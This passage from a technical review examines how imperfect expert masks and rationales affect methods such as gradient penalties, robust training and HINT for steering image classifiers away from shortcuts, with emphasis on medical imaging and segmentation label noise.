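Random errors do not cancel out in this model, because the penalty is a square and so never negative. A correct mask in one case cannot offset a wrong penalty on x1 in another. Only the shares p1 and p2 matter, so swaps scattered at random do as much harm as the same number from one careless annotator. When half the masks are swapped, they contain no information about which feature is the cause, but they still penalize both weights equally, just as weight decay does, and the model spreads its reliance over two correlated features.

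Raising λ does not solve the problem either. With 20% of masks swapped and λ = 10, the weights are (0.31, 0.07). Both have shrunk, and the shortcut's weight has risen slightly relative to the true cause's.

### Matching a saliency map to a mask

The gradient at a single pixel is hard to interpret, so later researchers applied constraints to coarser saliency maps. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which is used to compute a common type of saliency map called Grad-CAM. In ResNet-18, a widely used network, that layer reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so a lung nodule 9 pixels across could fit inside one cell. A one-pixel error in marking the nodule's edge would hardly matter, but the constraint also could not separate the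 nodule from the tissue beside it.

The researchers tested this on images of sugar beet leaves, some of which had a fungal disease. A network trained on images that recorded many wavelengths of light reached 99% accuracy, partly by relying on the gel under the leaves. With the penalty, accuracy on similar images fell to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50% and the constrained one 82%.

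Some methods reward a model for using the region that the expert marked, instead of penalising it for using others. The simplest version compares the map with the expert's mask directly:

explanation loss = sum over regions of (saliency − expert's mark)²

Here the expert marks relevant regions 1 and irrelevant regions 0, so if a radiologist's outline of a collapsed lung includes the chest drain, the drain is also marked 1. Using the drain then brings the model's map closer to the mask, so the matching loss encourages the shortcut. A gradient penalty on everything outside the outline would let the model use the drain but wouldn't reward it for doing so. Researchers have since designed losses for imprecise masks, which a later section covers.

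*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods that penalise wrong reasons or retrain the model to stop using them with one, HINT, that rewards right reasons. HINT came from work on ranking image regions for answering questions about pictures. On pictures of clothing with a misleading square, a network trained on labels alone scored 58.3%, HINT scored 58.2%, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored 89.4%. HINT did much better on digits, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%. Rewarding a model for using the right region evidently does not guarantee that it will ignore the wrong one.

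Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much saliency maps still highlighted the forbidden square after training. For the digits, the gradient penalty reduced this score from 23.1% to 0.0% on a map made from input gradients, which it directly penalises. The score was still 13.3% on Grad-CAM and 32.1% on LIME, which tests the effect of hiding parts of the image. A perfect score on the map used in training therefore does not prove that the map is faithful.

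### Changing the features that should not matter

A more direct approach is to alter the irrelevant features and train the model to keep its answer. Schramowski and colleagues copied training images, randomised the part that a user had marked as irrelevant and kept the label. On clothing images with misleading squares, test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy of each image and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. The user in this test was simulated, and its corrections were always right and complete.

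When a mask is wrong, this method turns an error in the reason into an error in the label. If the mask marks a tumour as irrelevant, the method adds training images in which the tumour is unrecognisable but the label is still "malignant".

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, developed the idea into what they call robust training. Their explanation loss is the largest prediction loss that can result from changing the masked features by up to a set amount. Finding this maximum exactly is difficult, so they tried three approximations: averaging over random changes, searching step by step for a damaging change, and calculating limits that the output cannot exceed.

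Their main argument against the gradient penalty is that it constrains the model only at the training cases. For example, a hospital stamp might be absent (t = 0) or present (t = 1), and a model's output might depend on it as 3t² − 2t³. The gradient is 6t − 6t², which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. The penalty would therefore be zero for every training case, yet the output rises from 0 to 1 when the stamp appears. Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a small neural network, whose decision boundary was unaffected by the shortcut at each training point but curved between them.

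They also analysed the problem mathematically for a simpler family of models with one shortcut feature. With zero gradients at the training points, the output can stay stable elsewhere only if the model is very smooth, meaning that its output changes slowly. Developers can encourage smoothness with strong weight decay, but this also weakens the response to relevant features. Robust training gives a different limit:

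change in output ≤ 2C × r × δmax × fmax

Here r measures how rough the model is, δmax is the largest possible change in the shortcut, and fmax is the model's largest output. C is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. If training covers the possible values of the shortcut well, C is small and the output must be stable, even if the model is not very smooth.

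Robust training doesn't help if the masks are wrong, because it extends the mistaken constraint to inputs between and around the training cases. In the two-feature example, adding random noise with variance σ² to the masked features raises the average squared error by σ²(p1·w1² + p2·w2²). This is the gradient penalty with σ² in place of λ, so swapped masks push weight towards the shortcut in the same way.

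Robust training also becomes less effective when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyzed a case in which D irrelevant features each equal the answer exactly, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90. The number of irrelevant features can be much larger in practice, since a mask on a medical image may cover tens of thousands of pixels.

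Combining the two approaches worked best. In a version of the digit test where half of each image was misleading, the combination reached an average accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 72.5% for the gradient penalty alone, 68.1% for robust training with calculated limits alone, and 15.1% for training on labels alone.

The results on skin lesions were less encouraging. About half the non-cancerous images contained a coloured patch, and the masks marked the patches. With labels alone, the network correctly classified 55.9% of non-cancerous lesions without a patch and 79.6% of cancers. The gradient penalty changed these figures to 67.1% and 63.2%, and the best combined method gave 69.6% and 70.4%. Both methods therefore missed more cancers on this test than training with labels alone, even though the masks were good. Some of the original success on cancers probably came from the shortcut, because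 a network that associates patches with non-cancerous lesions will tend to associate their absence with cancer.

### Keeping the gradient small nearby

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combined the two ideas in a single term. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near a training case when only the masked features change:

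explanation loss = largest size of (mask × gradient) within a distance ε of the case

In the hospital stamp example, the gradient is zero at t = 0 but 0.54 at t = 0.1. A penalty that covers the neighbourhood around t = 0 would detect the model's reliance on the stamp, which the original penalty misses. As with robust training, finding the true maximum is impractical, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 samples random changes, Adv-R4 searches for a bad one, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit on the maximum. Cert-R4 gives the strongest guarantee but does not scale well to large networks.

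On digits with misleading squares, accuracy on each model's worst digit was 85.4% with the original gradient penalty, 88.1% with the combined method of Heo and colleagues, and 94.7% with Cert-R4. On skin lesions, worst-group accuracy for the same three methods was 63.0%, 70.9% and 71.5%, but Cert-R4's results had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, so its advantage is doubtful. Rand-R4 reached 78.2% on the lesions and Adv-R4 about 67%.

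Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks on purpose, using the digits and a set of skin images to which they had added coloured corner patches. The masks marked the squares or patches as irrelevant. The researchers moved some masks far from the patch, shifted others slightly, shrank some and enlarged others. Enlarging them did the most harm to R4, because the masks then covered parts of the image needed for classification. Moving or shifting them also lowered accuracy, particularly on the skin images, where the masks were larger. Shrinking them made little difference.

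The two-feature example suggests why marking too much as irrelevant does damage that marking too little doesn't. If masks mark the shortcut in only half of cases and never mark the true cause, the weights stay at (1, 0). This result makes incomplete masks look somewhat better than they are, since labels alone would already have given the right answer. If masks mark both features in every case, the weights are (0.37, 0.28).

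When an expert outlines disease, the mask of irrelevant pixels covers everything outside the outline. An outline that is too tight is therefore the harmful error, because the model is then penalized for using part of the disease. If the findings on R4 carry over, slightly loose outlines like those in LIDC-IDRI are safer than tight ones, provided that the extra margin contains no shortcut.

By contrast, the older methods (the original gradient penalty and robust training) lost accuracy at almost the same rate whichever way the masks were wrong. Cert-R4 did better than both when masks were shrunken, shifted or misplaced, but slightly worse when they were too large, probably because it enforces the masks more strictly. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

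They suspect that the older methods were insensitive to the type of error because much of their effect came from weight decay. When they left weight decay at its usual setting and removed masks, accuracy on the digits hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. Only Cert-R4, which they had trained without it, collapsed when no masks remained. On the skin images, most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer. So an improvement after adding a rationale constraint does not prove that the model learned from the rationales, since some of the gain may come from a general penalty that would work without them.

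### When a constraint leaves a good model

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, gave a more general account of when reasons help. They treat learning as a choice from a large set of possible models. Labels help identify the accurate ones. A rationale constraint excludes every model whose explanations differ too much from the expert's. With fewer models to choose from, training is less likely to pick one that fits the labelled cases by luck. The benefit depends on whether an accurate model remains in the set.

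In the two-feature example, a strict constraint requires zero weight on any feature marked as irrelevant. Correct masks still allow the right model, (1, 0). If every mask is swapped, w1 must be zero, and the best remaining model is (0, 0.9), with an error of 0.19 that more data won't reduce. If even one mask in a thousand is swapped, both weights must be zero and the model learns nothing. Pukdee and colleagues therefore allow some tolerance, τ, for explanations that do not match.

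Their main theorem limits the error of a model that satisfies the constraint. Leaving out small corrections for having explanations on only some cases, it states that with high probability:

error ≤ error of the best allowed model + 2 × complexity of the allowed set + a term for chance

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n cases. Tightening τ lowers complexity but can raise the error of the best allowed model. Pukdee and colleagues define the "goodness" of a constraint as the reduction in complexity minus any rise in that error.

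As the number of labelled cases grows, the complexity of both the full and the restricted set shrinks towards zero, and so does the benefit of the constraint, but any error from excluding the best model remains. According to this theory, imperfect reasons are most likely to help when labels are scarce and may do more harm than good when labels are plentiful.

The potential gain from accurate reasons is large. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features spread evenly in all directions, and an expert's reasons fix the direction of its weights to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The theorem's limit on complexity then falls to roughly a tenth of its usual value. Because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, the same reduction from labels alone would take about 100 times as many. But if the expert's direction is off by more than 0.1 radians, the correct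 model is outside the allowed set.

Pukdee and colleagues tested noisy reasons in a synthetic task, where models learned to reproduce the output of a small neural network. The training data consisted of a limited number of labelled cases, 20 cases with gradients, and 1,000 cases with neither labels nor gradients. They added random noise to the gradients, which served as the reasons. With a little noise, a direct penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues did better than training on labels alone when labels were few, and did equally well when labels were more plentiful. With a lot of noise, the direct penalty did poorly.

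Their own method was more resistant to noise. It alternates between a "teacher" model, which stays as close as it can to the current "student" while satisfying the constraint, and the student, which then learns from the true labels and the teacher's answers on unlabelled cases. In these experiments it did at least as well as the direct penalty and labels alone at every level of noise. They also tried replacing gradients with noisy versions of the correct output. These helped when labels were few. With more labels they brought no benefit and could make the direct penalty worse than labels alone, as the theory would predict.

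They also used real text with much cruder reasons. For restaurant reviews, a rule might be that the word "delicious" indicates a positive opinion, and the constraint made the model's gradients resemble the rule's. Such a rule ignores nearly everything in a review, but it is usually right about the opinion, so accurate models can still come close to satisfying it. Their method beat the alternatives at most of the numbers of labeled examples they tried.

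## What random reasons reveal about accuracy gains

A general penalty may produce part of the accuracy gain from a rationale constraint. Researchers can check how much the reasons themselves contribute by repeating the training with random reasons. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the real reasons did not produce the gain. The experiments below tested reasons as well as labels, but mostly on everyday photographs, simple drawings or text. Only two of the studies used medical images.

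### Better answers from meaningless marks

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested HINT, the method that rewards a model for using the regions people marked, on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. A model can often guess the answer from the question alone by giving the most common answer to similar questions in training. This shortcut fails on the dataset they used, VQA-CP v2, because its training and test questions have different mixes of answers. For example, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in training but "yes" in the test.

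HINT ranks the regions of a picture by how strongly each affects the correct answer, and penalises the model when this ranking differs from people's ranking. Shrestha and colleagues took a network already trained on labels and trained it further with HINT on the 9% of pictures in which people had marked each region's importance. They then repeated this with false marks, either inverted or random. They inverted the marks by subtracting each region's importance from 1, so the regions people had found most important became least important. For random marks, they gave each region a number between 0 and 1, which they either kept throughout training or drew again on every pass through the data.

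| Training | Test accuracy, new mix of answers | Training accuracy | Accuracy on a dataset with an unchanged mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human marks | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted marks | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random marks | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, redrawn random marks | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Penalty with no marks | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

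All four versions of HINT gained about 8 points on the test, with no statistically significant difference between them. A related method, SCR, reached 49.1% accuracy with regions taken from people's written explanations and 49.1% or 49.2% with false ones.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss made the network fit the training answers less well, including their bias towards "no", which helped on a test where "yes" was more common. The gains fit this explanation because they were mostly on yes-or-no questions. With human marks, accuracy on those questions rose from 41.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 65.2%. It rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which often require a model to find and count objects, and from 47.2%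 to 47.5% on all other questions.

A penalty that used no marks tested the account directly. It pushed the network to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training questions. This penalty contains no information about the pictures, yet the network reached 48.9% accuracy.

They also argue that a model with better reasons should not lose so much accuracy on its training data. This argument is much weaker than the results with inverted and random marks, because a model that stops using a shortcut usually does worse wherever the shortcut works, as the sugar beet network of Schramowski and colleagues did.

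The human marks did have some effect of their own. The network's ranking of regions correlated with people's ranking at 0.10 after training on human marks, about 0.05 after training on random ones and 0.01 after training on labels alone. On the dataset with an unchanged mix of answers, HINT also lost less accuracy with human marks than with false ones, although SCR did no better with human marks than with random ones.

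But the effect on the model's reasons was small. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most affected it was among the three that people had found most relevant. Even after training on real marks, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded by this measure.

A method that works equally well with random reasons would be a poor choice for a developer with unreliable experts, even though it might seem robust. Its accuracy would not improve if the experts' reasons got better, and a penalty that uses no reasons would cost much less.

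### When real reasons beat random ones

Two years later, Ying, Hase and Bansal showed in *VisFIS* (2022) that a model can learn from the content of marks if training uses them in several ways at once. Their method adds four terms to the loss. If a radiologist had outlined a nodule, the terms would work as follows:

- Sufficiency: the model should still give the right answer when everything outside the outline is hidden.
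- Uncertainty: when only the area outside the outline is visible, the model should spread its confidence evenly over all possible answers.
- Invariance: the area outside the outline should have little importance in the model's explanation, much as in the gradient penalty.
- Alignment: the model's importance scores should resemble the radiologist's.

The tests covered three sets of questions about pictures, each with one test set that had the same mix of answers as the training data and another that had a different mix. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the full method raised accuracy on the different mix from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random marks for all four terms, accuracy fell to 33.3%, lower than training on labels alone. The real marks must therefore have contributed something that random marks did not.

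An appendix to *VisFIS* reports what happened when only one term at a time received random marks:

| Term with random marks | Accuracy, familiar mix | Accuracy, new mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 69.9% | 36.7% |
| Alignment | 71.3% | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 72.6% | 44.2% |

Random marks in the sufficiency term removed the whole gain. This term hides part of the picture but keeps the label, so a wrong mark may hide the object the question is about and teach the model to answer without evidence. Random marks in the invariance term did no harm. Of the four terms, this one is closest to the gradient penalty, so marking the right regions seems to have added little to this kind of constraint, at least in this combination.

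Sufficiency training can also help without any human marks. When Ying and colleagues hid a different random part of each picture every time the model saw it, accuracy on the new mix rose from 36.8% to 39.1%. In the experiment that removed the gain, the same random part of each picture stayed hidden throughout training. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the experiment with fixed parts used the full method with all four terms. But an expert's mistaken outline also stays the same throughout training, so under this kind of constraint its effect is probably closer to the harm from fixed random parts than to the benefit from changing ones.

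The size of the gain depended on the dataset, the network and the number of training questions. On the new mix of answers, the full method beat the best training without marks by 4.7 points on the generated scenes, where software supplied exact masks. The gain was 3.1 points on photographs where the program that generated the questions also identified the relevant objects, and 1.9 points on photographs where people had marked the parts they needed by unblurring them with a mouse. Noisier marks may explain some of this decline, but the three datasets also differ in size and difficulty. With a larger network already trained on many other pictures and captions, the gain on the generated scenes was about 1 point. On one dataset, the marks helped most when the model had between 10,000 and 300,000 training questions.

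Ying and colleagues also tested HINT, and their results agree with the other paper's. With the smaller network, they found no clear advantage on any of their three datasets over training without marks.

### Arbitrary and incomplete masks

Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar check while comparing six methods on images of digits and clothing, where a misleading square in the corner served as a visual shortcut. They tested two kinds of faulty mask. An arbitrary mask was a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the image that covered neither the square nor the object. An incomplete mask covered only half of what it should have marked. The table gives the change in accuracy on digits, in percentage points, compared with training on labels alone.

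| Method | Arbitrary mask | Incomplete mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Altered copies of images | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

Friedrich and colleagues argue that an arbitrary mask should leave accuracy unchanged because it has no useful content. CDEP, which penalises the contribution of a marked region to the network's output, failed this check. On the digits, it gained almost as much from an arbitrary mask as from a correct one, so nearly all the improvement must have come from something other than the mask's content. On clothing, it gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones, so the content of the masks accounts for about a third of the improvement.

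RBR had the opposite problem, losing 22.1 points of accuracy on digits and 37.3 on clothing when given arbitrary masks. It penalises a more complicated measure of a feature's influence, based on second derivatives. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed and left the model guessing. The gradient penalty came closest to what a developer would want, because correct masks raised accuracy a lot and arbitrary ones changed it little.

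Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to faulty feedback, but their results support this better for some methods than for others. Training on altered copies of the images gained 29.4 points on clothing with correct masks but only 3.4 with incomplete ones, because half of each misleading square remained in the copies. Oddly, HINT gained 21 points on clothing with incomplete masks and none with correct ones.

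The test also left out the most worrying kind of error, in which an expert's mask mistakenly covers a real sign of disease, because the arbitrary rectangle covered nothing of importance. The experiments by Ghitu and colleagues, in which enlarged masks covered parts of the object, are a better guide to that risk.

### Why a closer match does not settle the matter

Researchers often offer a second kind of evidence: the model's saliency maps match the experts' marks more closely after training. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, shows that this match can change a lot with little change in diagnosis. Faruqui and Dubey used VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They trained four networks with a penalty on the share of each abnormality's strongest Grad-CAM saliency that fell outside its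 boxes.

The table compares training on labels alone with training at the highest planned penalty weight. The match is the share of the saliency map that lies inside the boxes. F1 combines the share of reported abnormalities that are present with the share of present abnormalities that the network reports. Average precision measures how well the network ranks images with an abnormality above images without it. All three run from 0 to 1.

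| Network | Match with boxes | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The match improved four- to elevenfold, while F1 rose by at most 0.037 and fell for one network. Most of the improvement in the match came at the lowest weight Faruqui and Dubey tried, a tenth of the highest. The gains in average precision are more encouraging. But they trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance. They also did not train a version with random boxes, so we can't tell how much of any gain came from the radiologists' knowledge. They used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to score them, and they caution that a better match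 does not establish that the maps are faithful.

In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison on skin images, a penalty on Grad-CAM reduced the share of the coloured patches that the maps highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%.

The match score can mislead because it treats the experts' marks as correct. Suppose experts mark the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung in 30 of 100 test X-rays. A model that always relied on the lung would match the experts in 70 cases, while one that had learned to use the drain wherever experts tend to mark it could match them in all 100. The second model would score better, although it would fail on new patients whose lungs had collapsed but who had no drain yet. Faruqui and Dubey combined all the readers' boxes for an abnormality into one region, so a box that only one reader drew, rightly or wrongly, counted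 as correct in both training and testing.

The score also depends on the method that produces the map, as the gradient penalty's results on the digits showed. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) examined this problem across explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which people correct models through their explanations. After training with a Grad-CAM penalty, a model's Grad-CAM maps still highlighted 1.5% of the misleading square, but its input-gradient maps highlighted 11.9% and its LIME maps 33.3%. The same model could therefore pass or fail an inspection depending on the map used.

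Penalising three maps at once cut the figure to 0.0% on input gradients and 3.5% on Grad-CAM, but it was still 27.9% on LIME. Accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below the 98.8% reached with the gradient penalty alone, which was as good as training on digits without squares. The squares' shades were random in the test images, so a model that still relied heavily on them should have made many more mistakes. LIME may therefore have overstated the square's role, and a low match score can be as misleading as a high one.

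In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, the most accurate model, trained with all four terms, had less human-looking explanations than a model trained on labels alone. Its importance scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the correct marks, compared with 0.29 for the labels-only model, though it was 7 points more accurate on the new mix of answers. Across individual answers, a closer match was associated with higher accuracy only when the explanation was also faithful. Among highly faithful explanations, about 90% of answers were right when the match was best and about 12.5% when it was worst. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had essentially no relation to accuracy.

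### Models that agree with one another

Training on reasons can also make separately trained models more alike. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) alternated between training a network on the labels and training it so that its internal features for the whole image resembled those for the marked part alone. In one task, the network had to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. The marks showed a part of the head that distinguished the two animals.

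With 50 training images, pairs of models trained on labels alone gave the same answer on 56% of test images, while pairs trained with the marks agreed on 92.7%. Tao and Shokri take this consistency as a sign that the models most probably used the same reasons.

The models were right only about 75% of the time, however. If two such models made independent errors, they would agree on about 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the images. To agree on 92.7%, they must make mostly the same errors. They disagree on 7.3% of images, so each is wrong alone on about 3.65%, and both are wrong together on about 21%. When one model was wrong, another would be wrong too about 85% of the time. (These figures are approximate, because the agreement and accuracy results come from different numbers of models.)

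The marks in this experiment were correct by design, so bad reasons did not cause the shared errors. The models may have picked up the same accidental patterns from the same 50 images. But if the marks had consistently pointed to the wrong feature, the models would probably have agreed just as much. When several models trained on one expert's rationales agree, their agreement shows that the training is stable but gives little evidence about whether the expert was right.

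Tao and Shokri provide better evidence in another test. They removed the bodies from the drawings and tested whether the same models could tell the triangles from the circles. Models trained with marks scored 77.2%, compared with 58.7% for those trained on labels alone and 61.6% for those trained with the gradient penalty. The rule the marks were meant to teach still worked on these images, so the higher accuracy is a fairly direct sign that the models had learned some of it.

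### Tests that separate the explanations

The most useful control is to train the same model with false reasons and the same settings. If the real reasons matter, random ones should produce a smaller gain, and inverted ones should usually do even worse. Developers should also train a model with a general penalty and no reasons, and tune it just as carefully.

The kind of random reason matters too. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to classify text using labels with explanations attached, then replaced the explanations with random words. Training with most kinds of random text still beat training without explanations, but words picked at random from a dictionary did no better, or slightly worse, on several datasets. The original explanations consistently did best, so only part of the gain came from coherent reasoning.

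*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports a similar distinction for explanations placed in a model's prompt rather than used in training. Swapping in explanations from other examples of the same task had mixed effects, while explanations from an unrelated task consistently lowered performance. Similarly, a reason taken from another patient with the same disease may still contain useful information, so it is a milder control than a meaningless reason.

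Developers also need test data on which the shortcut fails, such as X-rays from another hospital or of patients who have not yet been treated. Higher accuracy on such data does not show that the reasons caused the gain, since random marks raised accuracy on this kind of test in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues. Developers therefore need to test both the model trained with real reasons and the one trained with random reasons on this data.

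Another approach is to delete the marked region and measure how much the model's output changes. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, using photographs that experts had marked to show why a label such as "diagonal" or "symmetric" applied. Replacing the experts' regions with the image's average colour lowered a classifier's score for the label by 2.03 on average, compared with 0.38 for random regions of the same size. The classifier was trained on labels alone, but it was evidently using much of what the experts had marked.

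In the same experiment, deleting regions predicted by another network lowered the score by 2.80, more than deleting the experts' own regions did, although the predicted regions matched the experts' only moderately (a Dice score of 0.60). Deleting the whole image lowered it by 4.08. Deleting larger regions tends to have a larger effect, so a fair comparison must hold the area constant. Dadras and colleagues conclude that the regions people select and the regions that affect a classifier are related but not interchangeable. Deletion also shows only what a model uses. If experts had marked a chest drain and the model relied on it, deleting the drain would have a large effect, so the faulty reason would pass the test.

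To catch such errors, developers need some cases whose reasons they have checked independently. In computer-generated images the correct region is known exactly, and Shrestha and colleagues recommend building such datasets for this purpose. For clinical data, the nearest substitute is a small set of cases that other experts have reviewed carefully, with biopsy or follow-up results where these exist. The informative cases are those where the original reason turned out to be wrong. If a model depends on the original mistake in these cases instead of the corrected evidence, it has probably learned to copy the annotator rather than learned the medicine.

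Such a set has to be large because only the cases with faulty original reasons are informative. If a fifth of the original reasons are faulty, 200 checked cases will contain only about 40 informative ones. If the model follows the corrected reason in half of these, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Developers could find more faulty reasons by choosing cases on which the original readers disagreed, but they would then miss the mistakes all the readers shared.

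## Errors in regions drawn on images

Most research on badly drawn regions concerns segmentation, where a network learns to draw the region itself, so the mask is the label rather than a rationale. Segmentation experiments show which drawing errors a network copies and which it smooths out, but only some of the results carry over to classifiers that use masks as rationales.

### When the mask is the answer

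Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained four kinds of network to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They altered the training masks in various ways and tested the networks against the original masks.

| Change to the training masks | Fall in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Small random warping | None measurable |
| Unrealistically large random warping | 4–6% |
| Every mask shifted by 5 pixels | About 10% |
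| Every mask shifted by 30 pixels | 27% for one network, about 53% for the others |
| Left half of every tumour removed | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, on average half the tumour | None |

Random errors in the masks did little harm to the networks' performance, and consistent errors did much more. But the networks did not fully reproduce every consistent error. An exact copy of masks missing their left halves would have a Dice score of only 0.67 against the whole tumours, a much larger drop than the networks showed. Attaching some masks to the wrong scans did more harm than discarding those scans.

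The random errors in this experiment were unusually mild in one respect. The researchers warped or cropped each mask afresh every time it was used in training, so the network was trained on many different wrong outlines of the same tumour. A radiologist normally draws an outline once, so any error in it stays the same throughout training.

In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with errors added to the dataset itself. They used 500 heart ultrasound images with masks for the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium. Random errors could affect any of these structures. Systematic errors repeated one of three mistakes: leaving part of the ventricle unmarked, drawing the outlines too tight, or labelling the wall as part of the ventricle.

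Random errors had little effect on a standard segmentation network. Systematically tight outlines and merged structures harmed its performance much more, but it still did reasonably well when the outlines left out part of the ventricle. The network was robust to systematic errors in up to about half of the images.

The usual loss function explains much of this. Suppose that across many similar tumours, 70% of the masks include a pixel at a certain distance from the centre. If the network outputs p for that pixel, its average cross-entropy loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Developers usually count a pixel as tumour when p is above 0.5. The network's outline therefore settles where half of the masks would include the pixel, which is the median of the experts' edges. (A loss based on the Dice score, which Vorontsov and Kadoury used, puts the cut-off somewhat lower,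 but the reasoning is similar.)

If experts draw the edge too far out as often as too far in, the median is the true edge. If they all draw it two pixels too far out, the median is also two pixels too far out, and more scans will not correct it. The median also tolerates a consistent error in a minority of masks, so if 30% of outlines are three pixels too tight and the rest are right, the network should learn the right edge. If 60% are too tight, it should learn the tight edge.

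### Real drawing errors are not evenly scattered

This argument assumes that faulty masks are equally common on every kind of image, but errors cluster where the image is hard to read. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) searched CT scans of blood vessels for patches that looked almost identical but had very different masks. Extreme errors were most common where contrast was low and in vessels with a cross-section under 2 mm². A fault that affects few masks overall could therefore affect most masks of small vessels, and the network would learn it only for those vessels.

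Errors can also differ between groups of patients. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, point out that annotators often draw outlines too wide or too tight when contrast is poor, for example on certain skin tones. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that training on biased masks amplified bias between age groups.

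Parikh and colleagues propose a check that does not need perfect masks. They train a network on part of the data, use it to segment the rest, and look for pixels where its confident predictions differ from the annotator's mask. They then measure whether the annotator's mask has too many pixels or too few, which a Dice score cannot show. But if all the masks are too loose, the network will probably produce loose masks too, and the check will find few errors. The check works best when one group has cleaner masks than another, and they acknowledge that it may pick up the network's own systematic errors.

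Automatic repair also works poorly when many masks share the same error. Islam and colleagues flagged suspicious masks during training and replaced them with the network's own recent predictions. When 12.5% of the masks were too tight, this raised the Dice score between the faulty masks and the originals from 0.52 to 0.87. When half were too tight, the score reached only 0.54. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) argues that correcting such a bias without a reference is almost impossible, and uses a small set of carefully checked masks to estimate the bias.

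When an annotator misses a lesion altogether, training penalises the network for finding it. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in microscope images, where annotators often leave a crowded group of cells blank if they are unsure how to separate them. The researchers gave unmarked pixels less weight in the loss. This almost eliminated the problem, but early in training the network drew cells too large, because the loss now penalised false positives less.

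Missed lesions also distort testing. In *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026), a brain-scan network seemed to produce more false alarms than its rival, but many of these looked like real lesions missing from the reference standard.

A large dataset can make up for some poor masks. In *Good Enough*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) replaced the masks in four collections of abdominal CT scans with the output of seven segmentation models of varying quality. Networks trained on better masks usually did better, but the benefit levelled off early in the largest collection, which had 5,200 scans. When the researchers trained the networks further on careful masks from another, smaller dataset, the quality of the original masks hardly mattered. They suggest that experts should spend their time on the smaller dataset. The same advice may apply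 to rationales, but the study tested only segmentation.

### When the mask only guides a classifier

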